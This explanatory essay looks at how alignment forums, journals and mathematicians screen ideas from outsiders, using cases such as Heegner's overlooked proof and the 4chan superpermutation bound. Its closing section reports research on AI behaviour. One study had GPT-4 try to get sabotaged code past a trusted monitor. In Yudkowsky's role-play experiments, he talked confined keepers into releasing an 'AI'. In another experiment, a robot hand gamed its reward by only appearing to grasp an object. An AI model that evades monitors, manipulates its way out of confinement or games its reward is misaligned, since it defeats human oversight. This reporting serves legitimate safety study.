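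Such advice can also discourage people with better ideas. One reader was working on a theory in the style of the early cyberneticists, who studied control and feedback in machines and animals. Having used AI only to organise the reasoning, the reader half-believed that the warning did not apply, but kept working with a sense of dread. None of the experts they contacted replied. Another commenter agreed that the typical claimed breakthrough isn't real but objected to ruling out real ones in advance, because people in blind tests had rated some AI-generated research ideas as highly as human ones. That evidence is compatible with the warning, since an idea can seem promising to a judge and still fail when somebody tests it.

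### A demand for pseudocode

One LessWrong author claimed that the alignment field's ways of solving problems were flawed and might make alignment unsolvable. A reader asked for pseudocode (an outline of a program in ordinary language) or a testable mechanism. The reader had also asked Claude to pick out whatever was testable and mechanistic in the argument.

The author replied that this demand filtered out new ideas. He argued that a forum comment was too short for a full algorithm and that the reader had apparently not looked at the papers and prototypes he had offered. He also argued that the number of possible solutions and failures grows much faster than a community can add reviewers, so a narrow filter will miss more and more good ideas. He supported this with a long ChatGPT assessment of whether his points were coherent and internally consistent.

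The author was right that a short comment cannot hold a complete proof, and that someone who wants to refute a proposal should look at its supporting papers, but the reader had asked for much less than a proof. ARC's builders described their methods in a few paragraphs, which was enough for a breaker to find a case where each one failed. A comment has room for a few lines saying what a system would take in, what it would do and what result would count as failure, but the author's reply included nothing like that.

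ChatGPT's assessment does not help him either, because a false theory can be consistent. If the number of proposals really does grow faster than the number of reviewers, reviewers need quicker tests, and asking for a mechanism is one of the quickest. It would be a poor test for some valuable work that may not involve a mechanism, such as showing that two researchers mean different things by "alignment". But his claim was about how to solve problems better, so it was reasonable to ask how the solution worked.

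### A ban and a complaint

In the other case, a newcomer proposed a metric of AI alignment based on the preservation of life. By his account, a LessWrong moderator first found his post too simple, then found it too complicated after he added detail. After he simplified it, the moderator wrote that he had a general policy of not reading such a post closely enough to decide, and did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The newcomer emailed the team, got no answer, raised the matter in the open thread, and was banned.

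He took his complaint to the EA Forum, where he accused the moderators of creating an echo chamber and asked how many others they had turned away. A reader there looked at the rejected post and told him its ideas were scattered and very hard to follow. He thanked the reader for the honest feedback, agreed that he should have reordered the paragraphs and cut the digressions, and said he would have done so if anyone had told him earlier.

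His own admission makes the rejection look reasonable. A reader with no stake in the decision could not follow the post, and the moderators had many others to read. The ban is harder to defend on these facts, although they come only from his account. He had used a route that LessWrong recommends for contesting a decision. The moderators had also given him conflicting advice about length without telling him that the main problem was the order of the argument, while a stranger gave him a useful explanation in two or three sentences.

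Neither case shows that the forum rejected a sound solution. The metric's author wanted someone to find ways it would fail, but nobody on LessWrong did, so the next person with the same idea has no counterexample to read there.

### Reviewing posts in detail

A post that passes screening can still be wrong, and commenters check arguments unevenly. In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to get closer to academic peer review by publishing detailed reviews of selected Alignment Forum posts. Among other things, they wanted to learn whether researchers could give useful feedback on work outside their own part of the field. They reviewed, for example, a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about what AI developers could do with vastly more computing power.

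LessWrong has also tried having a larger group review posts. In the annual LessWrong Review, users nominate posts from an earlier year, write reviews and vote on which posts were the most valuable. The moderators hoped it might provide some of the review that many alignment researchers wanted, and in one round they let people nominate work published elsewhere.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was sceptical. He agreed that much alignment writing was confused or asserted points without arguing for them, but wrote that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix this, which he didn't expect. He predicted that reviewers would repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing and say little about the details, though he would find comments on the details useful. In his view, commenters on the two sites seldom engaged with details,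 and most did not know enough machine learning to judge them in a technical paper.

One commenter replied that reviewers don't need to make fewer mistakes than authors, as long as they make different ones. For the same reason, a second reader can rescue a paper that an editor wants to reject. Shah agreed that he had overstated his point but still did not think reviewers would catch the errors. Another commenter suggested splitting each review into two parts, one on the importance of the work and one on its methods, so that a reviewer who thought a project pointless would still have to check its methods.

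Despite his objection, Shah was already reviewing alignment work. He had written several technical reviews as comments in the previous six months and often gave authors feedback in private. He estimated that making the private feedback public might take ten times as long, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. Published comments therefore understate how much checking alignment researchers do, but newcomers without contacts get little benefit from private feedback.

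Researchers who avoided academic journals and conferences had their own complaints about them. Even a fast decision might take four months. Most reviewers knew little about alignment, so they often objected to things that did not matter. Many also put little effort into their reviews. Alignment researchers without academic training also found it hard to write the kind of paper that machine-learning conferences accept.

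A doctoral student in AI safety argued on the EA Forum that this was no reason to trust comment threads instead. Commenters cannot stop publication, so the author has less reason to answer them. If an argument is still unresolved after six replies, the post stays up and hardly anyone reads the exchange. The student's own paper, which argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, had appeared in an ordinary peer-reviewed journal. This suggests that outside reviewers can be less hostile to the subject than many alignment researchers assume, though one acceptance does not show how many similar papers were rejected.

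### What votes measure

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether votes on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum predict later judgments of quality. Researchers could easily compare the karma a post earned in its first week with its votes in the annual review, but many of the same people would have cast both sets of votes, so a close match might mean only that their opinions hadn't changed. A better test would use an outcome that voters could not influence, such as whether an experiment later confirmed a post's prediction.

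Scattered evidence suggests that votes are at best a rough guide to a post's quality. In March 2023 a user posted an AI-generated essay about alignment as an experiment and got some upvotes. A moderator has since seen posts that were clearly AI slop reach about 20 karma. By contrast, the doctoral student's theoretical paper on limiting a dangerous AI system appeared at a leading conference, but the Alignment Forum post about it got 22 votes and one comment. The student thought the community had overlooked an important result. Other readers disputed parts of this account, and a correct theorem can still be of little practical use, so the low score does not prove the voters were wrong.

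Votes also depend on who takes part. When moderators discussed reviewing alignment work from 2018, a researcher at a Berkeley centre for AI safety counted only two of the centre's ten or so graduate students as active on the Forum, and could name just one person each from the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He thought the Forum mostly represented researchers close to MIRI, and that they and the rest of the field had little idea why the other side's work might be useful. If so, one group's vote on the other's research would be a poor measure of its value, but newcomers might take the official-looking ranking seriously.

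Another researcher replied that it would still be useful for one group to point out which of the other's papers it found valuable. That seems right if the ranking is clearly labeled with whose opinion it is. A single score doesn't distinguish a post that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the field finds excellent, and a post with an unusual idea is more likely to be the second kind.

### A journal for alignment

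In early 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced the Alignment Journal, meant for work that deserves more careful checking than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine-learning conference. It will concentrate at first on foundational research, including theories of how AI agents behave, formal safety proofs and the theory behind interpretability. Its advisory board began with four members:

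| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Marcus Hutter | Senior researcher at DeepMind and honorary professor at the Australian National University |
| Scott Aaronson | Professor of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin |
| Victoria Krakovna | Research scientist at Google DeepMind |

The editors think that expert attention is scarce and that journals get too little of it because they don't pay for it. They therefore plan to pay reviewers and credit them by name. For each accepted paper, the reviewers will also write a short guide explaining whom the paper is for, what it contributes and what its weaknesses are. A reader outside the field would learn much more from this guide than from a karma score or acceptance alone. Writing it should also make it harder for a reviewer to approve a paper without understanding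 it.

AI tools will help to find suitable reviewers, flag errors that software can check, and compare reviewers' comments with the paper. This comparison could protect authors from reviewers who misread their work, a common cause of mistaken rejections. The editors say they will continue only if the research community finds the journal useful. They also say they will publish figures on their speed, their reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, but these would not measure how many sound papers the journal had rejected.

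Some of the most unusual work may still lack a venue. A philosopher asked whether Riedel and MacKinlay's journal would consider speculative arguments about questions nobody yet knows how to state clearly. The journal needs an editor competent in each subject it covers, and its organisers feared that seeming even slightly soft could damage a new technical journal. They asked for examples of philosophical papers they ought to accept, but made no promise.

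Others worried about a flood of bad submissions. One commenter proposed that authors put down a deposit large enough to pay reviewers who had to reject their work as slop, a harsher version of the $10 fee suggested to curl. The organisers liked the idea but expected universities' finance departments to object. Someone not speaking for the project also saw some promise in using submission fees to help pay reviewers. There is some reason to think such charges may be unnecessary. The physics journal *Quantum* waives its publication fee for almost anyone who asks, and one of its reviewers reported that its editors still managed to keep poor papers away from reviewers.

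When the Alignment Journal was announced, its editors expected to open for submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They hope to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, but warned that the first papers would take longer. Donors have paid for the first year.

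## Sound work that was ignored or rejected

Mathematics has the clearest known cases of false rejection, because a proof that was right in 1952 is still right. Three correct results from people who held no university post in mathematics waited very different lengths of time:

| Result | Made public | Others confirmed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurt Heegner's solution to the class number one problem | 1952 | 1967 to 1969 | 15 to 17 years |
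| An anonymous poster's bound on superpermutations | September 2011 | October 2018 | 7 years |
| Aubrey de Grey's bound for colouring the plane | April 8, 2018 | From April 10, 2018 | Days |

### Heegner's missing readers

Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in exactly one way, but this can fail in a larger number system. If numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5 are allowed, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of those four factors breaks down further. The class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and is 1 when it holds. Mathematicians knew nine negative numbers whose square roots produce a system with class number 1, ending with −163. Carl Friedrich Gauss had guessed in 1801 that there were no others. Two mathematicians proved in 1934 that there could be at most one more, as Stark (2007) recounts in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*. The class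 number one problem was to rule out that tenth case.

Heegner had worked in electronics for many years before he turned to mathematics in about 1933. He lived in considerable poverty after the war and was seriously ill around 1950, probably from a stroke. He was 58 when he published his solution in a journal paper, *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952). Experts rejected the proof after it was published, some without reading it.

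Heegner argued that every system with class number 1 yields a whole-number solution of *y*² = 2*x*(*x*³ + 1). He then found all the solutions, such as *x* = 2 and *y* = 6, and confirmed that they led to no new systems. The difficulty was in an earlier step, where he needed certain complicated functions to take whole-number values and stated without proof that they did.

In 1954 Bruno Schoeneberg reviewed the paper for *Zentralblatt für Mathematik*, a German reviewing journal that had once employed Heegner. He wrote that he could not understand several parts of the proofs. The mathematician Samuel Patterson, who wrote a second review in 2011, judged that neither Schoeneberg nor the American reviewer had made much effort to follow the argument in detail.

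Experts then commonly raised a more specific objection, that Heegner had relied on an unproved conjecture by Heinrich Weber. Harold Stark calls this "absolutely false". Heegner had used the conjecture elsewhere in the paper but not in this proof, so a reviewer could have dismissed the objection by tracing which results the proof used. Instead, participants at a 1963 conference in Boulder, Colorado, reaffirmed the view that Heegner was wrong. Stark had come across the paper that year while working on the tenth case for his doctoral thesis. He later called the conference's verdict fortunate for him, "if not for mathematics", because it let him graduate in 1964.

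Stark and Alan Baker each solved the problem in 1966, leaving no doubt about the answer. Stark's paper also outlined what Heegner's proof really involved, and other mathematicians went back to it. One of them, Bryan Birch, describes in *Heegner Points* (Birch, 2004) how he first saw Heegner's paper in 1966, after hearing that it was wrong. He had to read Weber's book first, and his German was poor. By the end of 1967 he had decided that Heegner, who had died in early 1965, was right.

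Birch thinks the delay happened mainly because by 1952 nobody knew Weber's book well enough to appreciate the proof. The theory had been out of fashion for half a century, and Heegner wrote in what Birch calls an "amateurish and rather mystical style". Patterson thinks some of the scepticism was justified. The older literature contained mistakes, and Heegner was the first to use the full theory to solve an open problem. Earlier authors had mostly used it to derive formulas that others could confirm by different means. A careful reviewer would therefore have had to check the foundations as well as the paper.

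Heegner's standing probably mattered too, though this is harder to establish. Patterson suspects that leading German mathematicians might have made more effort for an established colleague. They knew little about Heegner. Birch thought he taught at a school in East Berlin, while Patterson calls him a private scholar in *The life of Kurt Heegner*. Patterson also mentions "very imaginative stories" that circulated for lack of facts.

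The paper containing Heegner's rejected proof also dealt with congruent numbers, which are whole numbers that can be the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. For example, 5 is the area of a triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6. Heegner proved that every prime that leaves remainder 5 or 7 when divided by 8 is a congruent number. Birch says this part was clearly correct, but nobody noticed that it contained a valuable new method. Birch and others developed the method into what are now called Heegner points, which led to a major theorem by Benedict Gross and Don Zagier in 1982, thirty years after the paper appeared.

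### A proof on 4chan

The first season of the anime series *The Melancholy of Haruhi Suzumiya* has 14 episodes, and fans disagreed about the best order to watch them in. On September 16, 2011, someone on the message board 4chan asked for the shortest list of episodes that would include every possible order. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mystery Math Whiz and Novelist Advance Permutation Problem* (2018), an anonymous user replied within an hour with a proof that the list needed at least 93,884,313,611 episodes, and asked readers to look for loopholes.

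Mathematicians call such a list a superpermutation. With three episodes, the list 123121321 contains all six orders in nine viewings. The anonymous user showed that for *n* episodes the list must have at least *n*! + (*n* − 1)! + (*n* − 2)! + *n* − 3 entries.

The argument is easiest to follow with four episodes, which can be watched in 24 orders. Someone who has just watched 1234 can watch episode 1 again to complete the order 2341, then 2 to complete 3412, then 3 to complete 4123. Watching 4 next would only repeat 1234. The 24 orders therefore fall into six groups of four, and moving from a finished group to a new order takes at least two viewings instead of one. The list needs four viewings for the first order, one for each of the other 23 and at least five extra for changing groups, so at least 32 in total.

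The 4chan user found that at least one more viewing is needed. The groups belong to larger loops of three groups each, so the viewer has to enter at least two loops. A move of two viewings cannot both leave a group that the viewer has just finished and enter a new loop. The total is therefore at least 33, and a list of that length exists.

Hardly any mathematicians saw the proof. Nathaniel Johnston found a copy on a fan website while searching for work on superpermutations. Quanta Magazine dates his discovery to a few days after the post, but Scientific American's *How Anime Fans Stumbled upon a Mathematical Proof* dates it to 2013. Johnston thought the argument plausible but did not check it carefully. At the time, mathematicians believed they knew the exact length of the shortest list, 1! + 2! + … + *n*!, so a lower bound did not seem very interesting.

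In 2014 the mathematician Robin Houston disproved that belief by finding a list for six episodes with 872 entries instead of the expected 873. The lower bound was now useful, but still nobody checked it. In October 2018 two specialists wrote in a new paper that nobody had improved on a bound from 1993. When one of them announced the paper to an online group (Vatter 2018), Houston replied within two hours that someone had improved on it. He added that the proof was "hard to cite" because it was on a wiki page credited to "Anonymous".

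Greg Egan, a science fiction writer who had studied mathematics, had just found a much better method for building short lists. His lists were only slightly longer than the anonymous user's minimum, so people now had a reason to check whether that minimum was right.

The discussion in Houston (2018), *The lower bound n! + (n-1)! + (n-2)! + (n-3)*, shows that the checking took less than a week. Houston could not follow the original anonymous proof, so on October 20 he posted one of his own. About six hours after Houston thought he had completed it, Egan found a gap and gave a sequence of moves that the proof did not cover. Houston went back to the anonymous proof, whose weak point was a loose definition of when a list had "visited" a loop. On October 22 he wrote down the properties that a proper definition would need, and an hour later he had one. Egan went through the result and found no flaw.

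Jay Pantone, a mathematician who had been working through the proof separately, then pointed out two apparent gaps. Both arose because he and Houston were using different definitions. On October 25, Pantone, Houston and Vince Vatter published a three-page version, *A lower bound on the length of the shortest superpattern* (Anonymous 4chan Poster, Houston and colleagues, 2018).

Reviewers had to work out a definition missing from the anonymous user's proof, but a few people did so in their spare time once they wanted to know the answer. Anonymity cannot fully explain the seven-year wait, since the Busy Beaver group listened to mxdys at once. That group had a place where people looked for such proofs, whereas mathematicians had no reason to look for one on 4chan.

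New results on the same problem now spread much faster when a program can check them. On July 26, 2026, Uku Raudvere posted a list for eight episodes that was shorter than Egan's. The same day, William Echols posted lists for nine and ten, produced with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Epoch AI's *Short Superpermutations over 8, 9, and 10* reports that all three passed an exact test the next day. The test only has to confirm that every order appears and count the entries, so it could not have checked the 4chan proof, which is about every possible list.

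### A graph that others could test

In 1950 the student Edward Nelson asked how many colours it takes to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians soon showed that the answer was at least four and at most seven, but improved neither bound for more than 60 years.

Seven points are enough to prove that at least four colours are needed. The corners of a triangle with sides of length 1 need three different colours. Two such triangles that share a side form a diamond, and if only three colours are available, its two far tips must match. Two of these diamonds can share one far tip and be turned until their other far tips are one unit apart. With three colours, both of those tips would have to match the shared tip and therefore each other, but points one unit apart must have different colours. Mathematicians call this seven-point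 figure the Moser spindle.

Aubrey de Grey is a biologist known for his claims about extending human life. He worked on the problem over Christmas 2017, as a rest from what he called his real job, according to Quanta Magazine's *Decades-Old Graph Problem Yields to Amateur Mathematician* (2018). He looked for a finite set of points for which even four colours were too few. His construction, in *The chromatic number of the plane is at least 5* (de Grey, 2018), has two parts:

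1. One arrangement of points contains 52 copies of a small figure. However someone colours it with four colours, at least one copy has three points of the same colour in a certain pattern.
2. A second arrangement contains the same figure, but no colouring with four colours can produce that pattern in it.

De Grey joined 52 copies of the second arrangement so that their small figures make up the first. The combined graph has 20,425 points and needs at least five colours, because using only four leads to a contradiction. He then removed points that the argument did not need.

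The paper de Grey posted on April 8, 2018, described a graph with 1,567 points, but a bug in his program had led him to remove too many. He admitted the mistake on April 10 in a comment on the polymath blog (2018). He also reported that Dustin Mixon and Boris Alexeev had tested the version with 1,585 points, using a different method, and confirmed that four colours were not enough. Aaronson added in *Amazing progress on longstanding open problems* that somebody else had checked the distances, and he thought it was time to declare the result correct. De Grey's final graph had 1,581 points.

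Mixon and Alexeev used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a set of yes-or-no decisions that satisfies a long list of conditions. *From two heptagrams to a 449-vertex 5-chromatic unit-distance graph* (Heule and Przybocki, 2026) describes the procedure for a smaller graph that also needs five colours. It has 449 points and 2,198 pairs of points that are one unit apart. For each point and each of four colours, the solver decides whether the point has that colour, which makes 1,796 decisions. Of the 9,241 conditions, 449 require each point to have a colour and 8,792 prevent the two points in a pair from sharing one. If no set of decisions meets every condition, the graph needs a fifth colour.

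Heule and Przybocki calculated the distances with whole numbers, because rounding could make two points seem one unit apart when they are not. The solver ran for about 2.3 hours and produced a proof that a separate program could check, so readers did not have to trust the solver.

De Grey's reception is imperfect evidence of how mathematicians treat strangers, because he had already taken part in an online mathematics project, and he proposed the search for smaller graphs to Terence Tao as another. But Mixon and Alexeev could test his graph without judging him or his argument, so the paper's mistake did little damage. In Heegner's case, experts did not read a correct proof because they wrongly believed he had made a mistake.

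In 2026 OpenAI proved that five colours are not enough either, which leaves six or seven as the possible answers. Heule and Przybocki note that the proof does not provide a graph and that nobody knows of one that needs six colours, so reviewers could not check the proof the way they had checked de Grey's claim. Samoilova (2026) reports in *Внутренняя модель OpenAI получила 372 новых решения математических задач* that the proof also exists in Lean, which reviewers could use instead.

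### What studies of gatekeeping have counted

These three cases cannot show how often outsiders are right, or how often reviewers overlook their correct work. Researchers have tried to measure parts of this, mostly in medicine and industry.

In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on a website for outsiders to solve. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the judges did not know who had sent each solution. Participants were more likely to win when a problem was further from their field. Women did significantly better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani link to women's position outside the scientific establishment.

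This is good evidence that a filter based on credentials in the relevant field would lose valuable work, but not that a typical outsider's claim deserves as much attention as an expert's. The participants were scientists who chose which problems to attempt, so those from other fields may have entered only when they had an unusually good idea. The study also counted winners, so we can't tell from it how many sound solutions the judges turned down.

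In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, of which 808 were eventually published. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to referees. On average, though, the editors and referees did fairly well. Papers that editors rejected at once later received fewer citations than those they sent to referees, and papers with low referee scores received fewer than those with high scores.

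The 14 rejections are weaker evidence against the editors than they seem, because the journals accepted only about 6 percent of submissions. Picking the same number of the 808 papers at random would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The result therefore does not show that the editors were worse than chance at finding the most influential papers, but it gives no sign that they were better.

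Citation counts are also a poor measure of correctness. Researchers may cite a paper because it is useful, fashionable or wrong. Heegner's paper would have scored badly by this measure for 15 years. The 200 manuscripts that were never published have no citations to compare, although they may include the journals' worst rejections.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at a university's medical school that used random assignment to separate the effect of a proposal's novelty from the choice of who reviews it. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 randomly assigned research proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. The researchers measured novelty by how many of a proposal's combinations of subject terms had not appeared in earlier papers. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close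 to their own expertise.

The second finding complicates the usual advice to find a specialist. Specialists may see faults that others miss, or they may demand more of work in their own field. Nobody compared the scores with how the research turned out, so it is unclear which explanation is right. For the same reason, the lower scores for novel proposals can't be counted as false rejections. They could be reasonable if unusual proposals fail more often.

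Journals do not always penalise novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined 20,538 manuscripts submitted to two biology journals and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. They rated a manuscript as more novel if it cited more unusual combinations of journals. The most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. But manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional had a larger advantage, of 16.3 points. An unusual idea seems to do best when its author connects it to work that reviewers know. Heegner wrote in an outdated vocabulary and the 4chan user cited nothing, so both would probably have done badly by this measure.

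### Rejected ideas in alignment

No well-documented alignment proposal has a history like Heegner's, in which a community rejected a sound solution and later accepted it. The lack of such a case is weak evidence that the forums have judged well. Mathematicians reread Heegner because Stark and Baker had shown that his answer was right, and nobody can yet confirm in that way that a method for controlling future AI systems works. The closest cases are ideas that prominent forum members dismissed but researchers later found useful for a more limited purpose.

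In 2001 Hibbard proposed rewarding an AI using a learned measure of human happiness, a plan Yudkowsky called "invariably fatal". In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues published a related method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for a second system. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. AI companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots.

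The ideas are similar, but there is no sign that the later researchers got theirs from Hibbard. They rewarded approval of particular behaviour instead of general happiness, and people kept giving feedback during training. Their success does not refute Yudkowsky, who was talking about an AI powerful enough to replace the people it was supposed to please. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. This is a small example of the failure he had predicted. He was right about the weakness, but a community that stopped working on the idea because the flaw was called "fatal" would have missed a useful method.

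The other case concerns confinement, or keeping an AI in a restricted environment. In 2002 Yudkowsky argued that people could not rely on confinement, because a superhuman AI would persuade someone to release it. To support this, he twice played the AI in a text conversation with a member of the SL4 circle who had resolved not to release it, and both times the other person gave in. He kept the conversations secret, so readers could not examine how he had done it.

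Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues returned to a form of confinement in *AI Control* (2023). They assumed that a capable model might be trying to sabotage its work, and asked how a developer could still use it safely. In their experiments, GPT-4 wrote programs, and a weaker but more trusted model checked them for hidden flaws and picked out suspicious ones for people to inspect. They then had GPT-4 try to get flawed programs past these checks and measured how often it succeeded.

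Control has since become an established area of safety research, but this does not mean the earlier dismissal was wrong. Greenblatt and colleagues were writing about models that people and weaker AI systems can still supervise to some extent, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about one that nobody could supervise. In 2002, the forums lacked a version of the idea limited enough for someone to test.
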